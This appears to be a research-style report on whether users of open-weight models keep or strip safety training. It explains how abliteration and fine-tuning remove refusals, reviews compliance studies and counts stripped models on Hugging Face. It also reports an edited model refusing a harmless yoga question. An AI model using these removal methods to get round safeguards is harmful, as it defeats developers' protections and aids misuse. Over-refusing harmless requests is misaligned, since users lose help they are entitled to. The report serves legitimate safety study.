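# Do users of open-weight AI models keep or remove their safety measures?

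## What safety does a downloaded model carry, and what can its users do with it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained numerical parameters, called weights, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually give these models safety training, which follows the main training run and teaches a model, among other things, to decline harmful requests. A reply that does so is called a refusal. People who download a model can leave its safety training alone, remove it, damage it without noticing, or put their own safeguard around the model. How often they do each of these bears on a common hope in AI safety that people will use safety measures once they are free.

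### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights layer by layer, and produces probabilities for the next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights, which store everything the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its habit of declining to explain some of it. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-20b, fits on an ordinary laptop. It has 20.9 billion weights in a file of 12.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

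*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of ways to release a model, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download. In the most open release, the developer also shares the training data and code without restrictions. "Open source" properly means something close to this, and most downloadable models fall short of it, so they are called "open-weight" instead.

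### What a company gives up when it publishes

A company that serves a model from its own machines sees every request and can screen prompts and replies, keep logs, ban accounts, or swap the model overnight. Anthropic used several of these powers on its hosted model Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and customers didn't have to install anything. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the model for all customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company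 trained that filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic also spent several weeks rewriting the rules of a biology filter, which had started out very broad, to let harmless uses through.

A developer can do none of this once the model is on someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledged this when it released gpt-oss, saying that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's own models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which people were downloading more than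 3 million times a month. A site that hosts the file can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but this does not remove copies already made. They add that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update. So a user who changes nothing keeps the safety training the model had on the day of the download, including its flaws.

Control over a model depends on who holds its weights, and that can change for the same model. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot served its Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, Moonshot could have patched or withdrawn the model for everybody. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run it without Moonshot, though a model with 2.8 trillion parameters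 needs a lot. Other companies also rent out access to open-weight models, and they then decide whether to use filters, logs and bans. Whoever runs a model, for themselves or in a product for others, is called a deployer.

### Safety in the weights and safety around the model

Safety training changes a model's weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI used it to teach the model to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. A jailbreak does not change the weights, so using one removes nothing from the model.

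Other safety measures are outside the model. A guard model is a separate model that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, so that an application can block the unsafe ones. Usage monitoring means that somebody looks at what people ask and acts on it. A system prompt is text that a deployer puts ahead of the user's words. It is also outside the weights, but it works only because the model was trained to obey it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system instructions above a user's. This helps a deployer who wants to restrict users, but it can't make a deployer restrict them, because whoever runs a downloaded model writes its system prompt.

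A download includes only the model's weights, so even before a user changes anything, the model has less protection than the same company's hosted service. A developer can publish a guard model alongside its main model, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but they point out that anyone who holds the main model can trivially switch such a filter off. OpenAI told developers that in some contexts they would need extra safeguards to match those it builds into its own products. It called its document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems.

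Weights can also be safer if the model never learned dangerous material, because deleting its refusals does not supply the missing knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training text for gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied such filtering as a safeguard against tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more than tenfold gain in resistance to later training on biohazards, compared with defences added after the main training run. In October 2026, Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), amid fears that autonomous AI could "turbocharge hacking" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Filtering has had mixed results,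 however. According to the review by Casper and colleagues, it works best when developers leave out whole scientific fields and does little about simple tendencies such as toxicity. The review also describes one attempt on gpt-oss that was ineffective.

Nearly all counts of modified models concern refusals, so from here on "safety in the weights" will mostly mean refusals. Refusals are unreliable even in unmodified models. Researchers measure this with a compliance rate, the share of unsafe test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The pilot in *Guardrails Under Test* put terrorism-related prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and two with their safety training deliberately removed. Each prompt was a single plain question with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. When the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed the stated purpose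 from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. These results show roughly how much protection users keep when they leave the safety training in place.

### From release to application

An open-weight model goes through more stages than a hosted one between developer and end user, and gpt-oss-20b illustrates most of them. OpenAI released it in August 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a site that hosts models for download). Each entry on a hub is a repository, and several repositories may hold copies of the same weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* repository at one point showed 7,394,917 downloads over the previous month.

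Seven million downloads could represent more or fewer than seven million users. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) explains that Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository and publishes nothing about individual users. A rented cloud machine may download the whole file again each time it starts afresh, while a thousand people who use the model through one company's servers may count as a single download.

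Next, someone may modify the model. Fine-tuning means further training on selected examples, and OpenAI advertises that users can fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on consumer hardware. A clinic might train it to write up notes. A hobbyist might train it on examples that contain no refusals, which produces an uncensored fine-tune, or edit the weights directly to remove refusals, which is called abliteration. Both methods produce a stripped model, which its maker will usually call "uncensored". The clinic's training may also reduce refusals, even if the clinic didn't want that or test for it.

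Third parties repackage models to run on ordinary computers. A quantised copy does this by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, often 4 bits per number instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI had already trained most of gpt-oss-20b at about 4 bits, which is why it fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, but third parties still repackage it. Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF*, for example, is a version in GGUF, a file format for home machines. Repackagers do the same for stripped models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for every stripped original on Hugging Face, and that only 24% of the people who strip models also repackage them. The files then spread from Hugging Face to other sites. Lin and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined five smaller hubs and found stripped models whose descriptions gave Hugging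 Face as the source.

Most home users never handle these files directly. They install a local program such as Ollama or LM Studio and type one command, and the program downloads the model. Ollama has its own registry and calls each download a "pull". An application, such as a chatbot or a document sorter, then sends text to the local program and shows the reply.

| Step | Who acts | What can happen to safety |
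|---|---|---|
| Release | Developer | Refusals go out with the weights; the company's filters and monitoring stay behind |
| Modification | Fine-tuner or hobbyist | Refusals survive, disappear on purpose, or weaken as a side effect |
| Quantised copy | Repackager | The copy inherits the state of its source; lower precision may weaken refusals |
| Hub and local program | Hub staff, program makers | Search results and defaults steer users towards an intact or a stripped version |
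| Application | Deployer | The deployer adds a system prompt, a guard model or monitoring, or adds nothing |

A few developers made the original models that most of these chains start from. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) back to 161 originals. Most of these models therefore start with whatever safety training those 161 received, if any.

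### Kept, removed, weakened or added

There are four possible outcomes. Safety is kept when the model's refusals reach the user largely as the developer made them. It is removed when someone deliberately takes out or reduces the refusals, and weakened when a change made for another purpose reduces them. It is added when a deployer installs its own safeguard, such as a guard model.

A deployer can keep, remove or weaken a model's built-in safety measures and also add new ones, because the first three concern the weights and adding mostly concerns what surrounds them. For example, a company whose model keeps declining legitimate medical questions might switch to a stripped version and then install a guard model with rules written for its own patients. The company would correctly be recorded as a removal in a count of stripped models and as an addition in a survey of guard models.

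Deliberate removal of safety measures and accidental weakening can also produce the same behaviour. If two modified models both answer 60% of unsafe prompts, we can't tell from that rate whether either maker intended it. The evidence of intent is mainly in models' names and descriptions, because people who remove safety measures tend to advertise it. Counting models on hubs is therefore a better way to find deliberate removal, but finding accidental weakening requires testing how models behave.

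A base model, which its developer publishes after the main training run and before any safety training, fits under none of the four headings. It continues a text rather than acting as an assistant, and it has no trained refusals to keep or remove, though it may have gaps in its knowledge if the developer filtered the training text. Counting every model that does not refuse would include base models and so overstate how often users remove safety training. A person who picks a base model because it has no refusals is harder to classify, because they have avoided safety training without removing it, and no count of stripped models will include them. Researchers who study hubs also often use "base model" for any model that a later one derives from, whether or not it has had safety training. This report calls that the source model.

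### Why keeping and adding are different tests

A high rate of users keeping a model's safety training would be good for the people who encounter those models, but it would be weak evidence about what users want. Users keep the training by default, while removing it takes a decision and at least some effort, and Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b to summarise their own email may never see a refusal. They count as having kept the safety training, though they may never have considered removing it.

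Users tend to take whichever version of a model is easiest to get, and that can be a stripped one. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to stripped models. One family of stripped models, Dolphin, powers 30% of them. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's registry, where users can download it with one command, and secondarily to how much its creator publishes. These developers had all chosen to build on a stripped model, so the finding doesn't show how developers in general choose, but convenience seems to have had a good deal of influence on which model these developers used.

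Adding a guard model is a stronger sign that a deployer cares about safety, because it takes effort. Several are free to download, but the deployer has to learn that they exist, choose one, connect it to the application, pay for the extra computing and accept that it will occasionally block a harmless request. The absence of a guard model is a less reliable sign that a deployer doesn't care. Someone who uses a model to summarise their own email probably doesn't need one, whereas a company that offers the same unfiltered model to teenagers as a companion has left out an important safeguard. An adoption rate counts these two cases the same way, so it means little without knowing who the deployers are and what they have built.

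## How is refusal removed from a model, and does the removal work?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't take a research laboratory, so a person's choice to keep them is some evidence of what that person wants. Researchers have removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than five dollars' worth of computing, and free tools can now do the same to small models in minutes. The two main methods are fine-tuning and abliteration.

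### Training on examples without refusals

A model learns to refuse from examples, and training it on other examples can undo this. These examples pair harmful requests with straightforward answers. Where the model would probably have replied "I'm sorry", the training makes that reply slightly less likely and the answer more likely.

The effect extends well beyond the training examples. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, covering subjects such as market manipulation. The models then answered many questions from a separate set about biological weapons, most of which they had previously refused.

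Much of the training data for open assistants in 2023 came from ChatGPT and included its refusals. The hobbyists who made the first well-known "uncensored" models that year deleted the refusals and moral lectures from this data, then trained a base model on what was left. A base model has no safety training to remove, but counts of stripped models include these models because their makers left the refusals out on purpose and advertised it.

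Researchers soon found that they could also reverse safety training that a developer had already completed. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes two such experiments. In one, a team removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. In the other, about an hour of training on 100 hand-picked examples, using a consumer graphics card, made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously rejected.

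These sums are small, but somebody still has to write or collect the compliant answers, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. Abliteration avoids both problems.

### Deleting a direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer adds its results to a running list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. The further the point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

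Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a direction from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. They repeated the calculation at different points in the model and kept the direction that controlled refusal best.

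The researchers then tested that direction on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models refused without intervention. When the researchers erased the direction from the models' activations, refusals fell sharply and the models produced the harmful text. When they added it to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the direction is a much better test of whether it controls refusals, because erasing something can break a behaviour for many reasons.

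The arithmetic for erasing a direction is called projection. Suppose a model had only two activations, with the values (3, 4), and that the second axis represented refusal. Removing the second axis leaves (3, 0), and the first number stays as it was. In general, for a point x and a direction r of length one, the calculation measures how far x lies along r and subtracts that much:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

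With x = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), the product r · x is 4, and subtracting 4 × (0, 1) gives (3, 0) again. In a real model, the refusal direction doesn't line up with an axis. If r were (0.8, 0.6), the product would be 4.8 and the result (−0.84, 1.12), so both numbers would change. Side effects can arise this way, because if the model uses part of the same direction for something else, the edit removes some of that too.

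Arditi and colleagues showed that, instead of repeating this subtraction every time the model runs, one can apply the same projection once to the weights that write to the activations. The effect is identical because the edited model can no longer write anything in that direction. The result is an ordinary model file of the same size that runs in the same programs. *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the word "abliteration" combines "ablation" and "obliteration".

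Removal is cheap mainly because so many refusals depend on the same direction that one edit disables most of them. If a model had unrelated mechanisms for declining to write malware and declining to defame a politician, somebody would have to find and disable each one. Finding the direction also takes only a few hundred questions, without answers, which the model reads but doesn't train on. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, compared with $200 for the earlier fine-tuning experiment.

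### Is it really one direction?

Later research suggests that describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing a request because it is dangerous, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Erasing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

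*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two relevant findings. One group of researchers found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. Arditi and colleagues had also warned that their direction might stand for something like "danger", and they called their paper an existence proof. The edit can still work because it only has to remove enough of the mechanism, but these complications help explain why some models keep refusing after an edit that works well on others.

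With some models, a company that uses a stripped version could also restore some refusals by adding a paragraph of safety instructions to the system prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but 22.6% of the time with Llama 2's default one, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B complied about equally often with or without a system prompt.

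### Automation

Abliteration still took some judgement in 2024, because the results depended on where in the model a person took the direction from and how strongly they removed it (Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). From late 2025, free tools began to make these choices automatically. They try many versions of the edit and score each one on how often the model still refuses and how much its replies to harmless prompts have changed. They then offer the versions that best balance the two.

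NPR reported in May 2026 that one of these tools, Heretic, needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it.

The laptop claim can only be true of small models. The larger models that Young edited took up between 44 and 66 gigabytes each, several times the memory of a cheap laptop. But this limit affects people who make stripped models much more than people who use them, because one person can edit a model on a rented machine and upload it for everyone else. The number of stripped models on Hugging Face rose steeply after the process was automated, as the next section describes.

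### Do stripped models comply?

A maker who calls a model "uncensored" may never have tested it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones for comparison. Sokhansanj used a script to select the modified models, favouring large and recent ones from a range of model families. All could run on high-end consumer hardware.

Each model received 50 unsafe prompts. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 drafted them, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. They cover dangerous instructions, prejudice, misinformation, and practices that European or Chinese rules forbid. Examples include requests for a phishing script aimed at elderly people and a job rejection letter that hints at the applicant's race or gender. Sokhansanj avoided the standard benchmarks because the makers of stripped models may have trained those models on them. Three of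 the prompts are simple jailbreaks, and the rest are plain requests.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as one with 70 billion. Compliance rose especially sharply for dangerous instructions, from almost zero to over 75%, and rose least for prompts about prejudice. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may not make these prompts a priority.

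Another model, GPT-5, sorted each reply into one of six categories, and Sokhansanj counted both full and partial compliance as compliance. To test the judges' reliability, Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared those labels with the ones given by five candidate judges. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on whether a reply complied in 99.7% of cases, while the weakest candidate, Llama 3.3 70B, agreed in 68.3%.

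This comparison probably explains some of the confusion over the study's headline figure. The September 2025 preprint gave 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones, and people still quote those numbers. Sokhansanj had used a version of DeepSeek R1 as the judge for the preprint, and it turned out to match the human labels 89.0% of the time. The journal's headline figure of 80.0% is better. The journal also published a two-page notice about the article in January 2026, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

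The study has weaknesses that a better judge wouldn't fix. Sokhansanj both edited the prompts and labelled the 300 replies, so the 99.7% measures GPT-5's agreement with one person. A second reader might have labelled some replies differently. Partial compliance can also be a few vague sentences of no use to anyone.

The word "unsafe" is also used broadly. More than a quarter of the prompts concern Chinese rules, and one of these asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few readers outside China would fault a model for writing.

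The five unmodified models included the originals of only a few of the 20 modified ones, so some of the gap could come from differences between model families. The script also favoured large and recent models, so the sample's 80.0% average may not hold for modified models in general.

Testing the same model before and after removal deals with the comparison-group problem. Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusal by fine-tuning and by abliteration, and asked the models more than 1,100 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological questions before removal and up to 95% afterwards.

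Young has the largest and most recent set of before-and-after measurements. Young made 42 edited models from ten originals in the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, and tested them on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits. An automatic judge decided which replies were refusals. On average, the originals refused 80.2% of the prompts and the edited models refused 31.5%. Rates for individual edited models ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%. The model that refused 90.1% had refused 89.3% before it was edited, so that edit did not reduce refusals.

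Young had limited how far an edited model could drift from its original on harmless prompts, which left some refusals in place. Young also tested eight stripped models that other people had published, and these refused only 6.4% of the prompts. Uploaders can accept more drift, and presumably they tend to publish the attempts that worked. A downloaded model therefore probably behaves more like the eight public ones, while Young's own 42 better indicate what a person gets from a single attempt at removing refusals.

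The results of such attempts depend partly on chance. When Young repeated ten of the edits from a different random starting point, the share of refused prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2.

| Test | Prompts | Answered by unmodified models | Answered by stripped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 50 on a broad range of subjects | 19.2% | 80.0% |
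| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3 | 283 on biological weapons | Typically under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Young, own edits | 972 from five collections | 19.8% | 68.5% |
| Young, eight public models | The same 972 | (same originals in part) | 93.6% |

For Young's tests, the table counts every reply that was not a refusal, which gives a higher figure than counting only harmful answers. A second judge found that 75.1% of the non-refusals from the 32 larger edited models were harmful. These models refused about a third of the prompts, so they gave harmful answers to roughly half of all the prompts.

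Young also examined a claim by the developer of a newer editing technique that the older kind of abliteration increasingly fails on recent models. If so, safety training might be getting harder to remove even though nobody designed it to resist editing. Young compared an older and a newer release from each family and found no general trend. Under the older kind of edit, the newer OLMo model kept far more of its refusals than its predecessor, while the newer Mistral model kept about the same share as its predecessor. A later section covers defences built specifically against such edits.

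### What removal costs in capability

If removing refusals also made a model much less capable, stripped models would be less useful and less worrying. Dombrowski and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first was a test of dangerous knowledge, with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Models rarely refuse these questions because the questions themselves are harmless. In biology, Llama 3 scored from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the models hardly changed these scores. Safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

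The researchers then multiplied each model's exam score by its compliance rate to estimate how much dangerous help it would give. For example, if a small model scores 55% on the exam, a large one scores 85%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests, the results are about 0.03 and 0.04, and the two models look equally safe. If both comply with 95%, the results are 0.52 and 0.81. The researchers call the difference between a model's results before and after removal the safety gap. It grew with model size in both families, and a developer who tests only the intact version won't see it.

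The product is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may still give poor instructions when asked. Young cites an experiment in which compliance rose much more than ability. Abliteration raised one model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

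Dombrowski and colleagues tested how well the models answered ordinary questions by asking them 100 trivia questions and having Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the replies. Models whose refusals had been removed by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliterated models scored about the same as the originals. Models fine-tuned on harmless data also got worse, which suggests that the damage came from training on a small set of examples and had little to do with losing refusals. The team could not abliterate the 405-billion-parameter Llama on its hardware, so it reported only fine-tuning results for that model.

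Arditi and colleagues had also found small losses. They compared the largest model in each of their five families before and after the edit. On tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The test has questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a model's caution probably helps it avoid false answers.

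The newest figures are similar on average. Across Young's 42 edited models, the mean score on five tests of knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But some individual scores fell much further, including one that dropped 13.2 points on a programming test.

Researchers like to include arithmetic among these tests because a small disturbance early in a calculation can spoil every later step, as *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains. But a good arithmetic score can hide serious damage. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison published on Hugging Face by a pseudonymous tester in 2026, describes an edited copy of Google's Gemma 4 that complied with 89.8% of unsafe prompts, up from 21.0% for the original. It lost only 0.7 points on the arithmetic questions it answered, but 14.3 points on truthfulness and 8.1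 on a test of difficult science questions. Its reasoning also got stuck in loops in 24% of cases, which a user would notice quickly. The same tester, who examined 23 edited copies of a smaller Gemma model for the Abliterlitics project, warns that a bad edit can harm a model's reasoning, its fluency or both.

Some side effects don't appear in tests of ability. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, studied how edited models make decisions, including economic ones, and found that abliteration made a Gemma model less confident and a Qwen model more confident. Neither model gained economic skill. An abliterated model acting on someone's behalf is therefore likely to decide differently from the original, even when the task is harmless.

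Fafuła also found that one published model came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the text the model received. Some of the poor performance that people blame on abliteration may come from packaging mistakes like this one.

The effect of removing refusal from the very largest models is less clear. *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration at that scale as uncertain and often damaging. The largest model Arditi and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters, and Young's largest had 32 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 40 times as many as the larger of the two. The evidence that removal is cheap and does little damage comes from models that a hobbyist can run or rent a machine for, which are also the ones most users of stripped models are likely to run.

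### Stripped models that refuse and intact ones that don't

Even the stripped models that work well refuse some requests. Those in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts on average. Errors and nonsense made up only 3.2% of their replies, and most of the other failures were real refusals, although the makers had advertised that the models wouldn't refuse anything.

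Unmodified models also answer some unsafe prompts. The five in Sokhansanj's comparison group complied with 19.2% on average. That average would be about 14% without one model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of R1, which complied with 39%. Young's ten unmodified models answered between 10% and 44% of the prompts.

How bad this is depends on which prompts the models answer. In the pseudonymous tester's comparison, the unmodified Gemma 4 complied with 21.0% of prompts, but these were mostly about copyright and misinformation, and it almost never complied with requests that would do direct harm. The mix of prompts probably also explains much of why Dombrowski and colleagues found compliance under 5% when they asked about biological weapons, while studies with broader sets of prompts found around 20%.

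Edited and original models can therefore overlap in how often they refuse. In Young's study, the model whose edit failed refused 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than any of the ten originals, while the most permissive original refused only 55.7%. On a model hub, the first would still count as stripped of its safety measures and the second as intact.

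## How many stripped models are there, and who makes them?

Nobody has tested every model on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* estimates that installing one takes at least ten minutes, so a single machine would need about 13 years just to install the 700,000 language models already on the site in June 2024. Researchers instead count stripped models by their labels: a repository's name, tags and description, and whatever the uploader discloses about the model's origins. Since August 2025 they have published three such censuses, with totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 12,360, each covering a different set of things. The number of distinct stripped models is much lower, probably about 4,000 in early March 2026.

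### Three censuses

Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories for 18 keywords, up to 9 September 2025. Most were words like "uncensored" and "decensor", but the list also included "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". A script then removed image generators, speech recognisers and other models that don't write text, but kept the doubtful cases. That left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Sokhansanj did not check a random sample to see how many were really stripped. The 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested can't be used to estimate an error rate, because a script had picked them partly for looking modified.

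Lin and colleagues used models' ancestry to find uncensored models that weren't advertised as such. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention whether it refuses anything, but it lists a collection of harmful material called toxic-dpo-v0.1 as training data. The model answered 92.7% of the researchers' harmful prompts. The researchers gathered 17,104 models, with data up to 1 July 2025, and linked each one to the models and training data it came from. Using descriptions, tags and a public directory, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored. They then trained a neural network to label the others based on each model's description and its relatives' descriptions. It marked 11,598 models as uncensored.

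When the researchers hid some of their own labels from the program, it guessed 98.9% of them correctly, while a plain keyword search got 74.2%. But the labelled examples were easy to classify, because the censored models came from companies and other official organisations that described their safety training, and the uncensored ones came from people who advertised the lack of it. The test included few, if any, hobbyists' models with vague descriptions, which are harder to classify.

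Lin and colleagues also put 55 harmful prompts to 84 of the models on their uncensored list and judged all 84 to be uncensored. This is a better check than any in the other two censuses, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only 48 of the 84 models were picked at random, 12 for each of four ways of making a model, and the other 36 were the source models of those picks. Compressed copies make up three quarters of the full list but only 12 of the random picks. Even though all 12 passed, up to 22% of the compressed copies on the list could be mislabeled, at the 95% confidence level. The 84 models also answered only 69.3% of the prompts on average, so some models on the list still refuse a good deal.

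10a Labs, a security research company, published the largest and latest census in September 2026. It searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had uploaded. This produced 17,727 candidates dated between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 read the information on each one, rejected 30.3% as false positives and sorted the remaining 12,360:

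| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges, which blend the weights of several models | 547 |
| Data sets for removing safety training | 178 |

The company acknowledges that no person checked GPT-5's sorting, and that it did not measure how many of the accepted repositories were mistakes or how many real ones the model rejected. The missing error rates matter because this is the only census that separates originals from copies in its headline figures, and much of what follows relies on it.

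Two news reports from 2026 give simpler counts. NPR reported at the end of May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July. A search for three labels should find far more models than a search for one, so the two counts probably used different search methods. Both are well below 10a Labs' total, presumably because uploaders don't have to tag their models and many mention the change only in the name or description.

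| Source | Data up to | Method | Total | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 1 July 2025 | Family relations, starting from labelled examples | 11,598 repositories | 84 models tested |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 9 September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 repositories | No random sample |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Keywords and prolific accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | 12,360 repositories | None |
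| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 | None reported |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Three tags | More than 6,500 | None reported |

### Why the totals differ

Most of the repositories in these censuses are copies. If one person strips a model and three others convert it for home computers, the census gains four repositories from one stripped model. Compressed copies make up 66% of 10a Labs' total and about 75% of the list in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Sokhansanj didn't separate copies from originals, but at least 53.5% of the repositories in that census contained files in GGUF, the format for home computers.

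Two censuses recorded how each model was made, and their totals are smaller without the copies. Lin and colleagues found 1,620 fine-tuned models, 548 abliterated ones and 744 merges by July 2025, or about 2,900 in all. 10a Labs counted 4,018 originals and merges by March 2026, which is the basis for the estimate of about 4,000 distinct models. That estimate is rough because a maker can upload the same weights twice and GPT-5 can misclassify a copy as an original.

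Keyword searches also pick up models that nobody stripped. For example, someone who trains a model to play a pirate or a therapist may tag it "roleplay" without removing its refusals. Many roleplay models are sexually explicit and do lack refusals, but the tag doesn't distinguish them from the rest. No one has measured how many of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were included by mistake in this way. The other two censuses each started with a pool gathered mainly by keyword and then discarded about a third of it. A similar correction would reduce 8,608 to around 6,000, but this is only a guess because the keyword lists differ.

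Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whatever the reason, so their list includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and two dated March 2022 on the hub, gpt-j-6b and gpt-neo-2.7B. It also includes at least two unmodified chat models from Mistral. One of the program's known mistakes was Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B, which has had safety training but whose description warns about unpredictable output. A few dozen models like these hardly change the total of 11,598, but they distort the list's download figures because several are extremely popular.

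The three censuses also cover different periods. The 10a Labs count starts in January 2024, so it leaves out the uncensored fine-tunes that hobbyists made in 2023, which the other two could include. Its total is therefore a little low as a count of everything on the hub.

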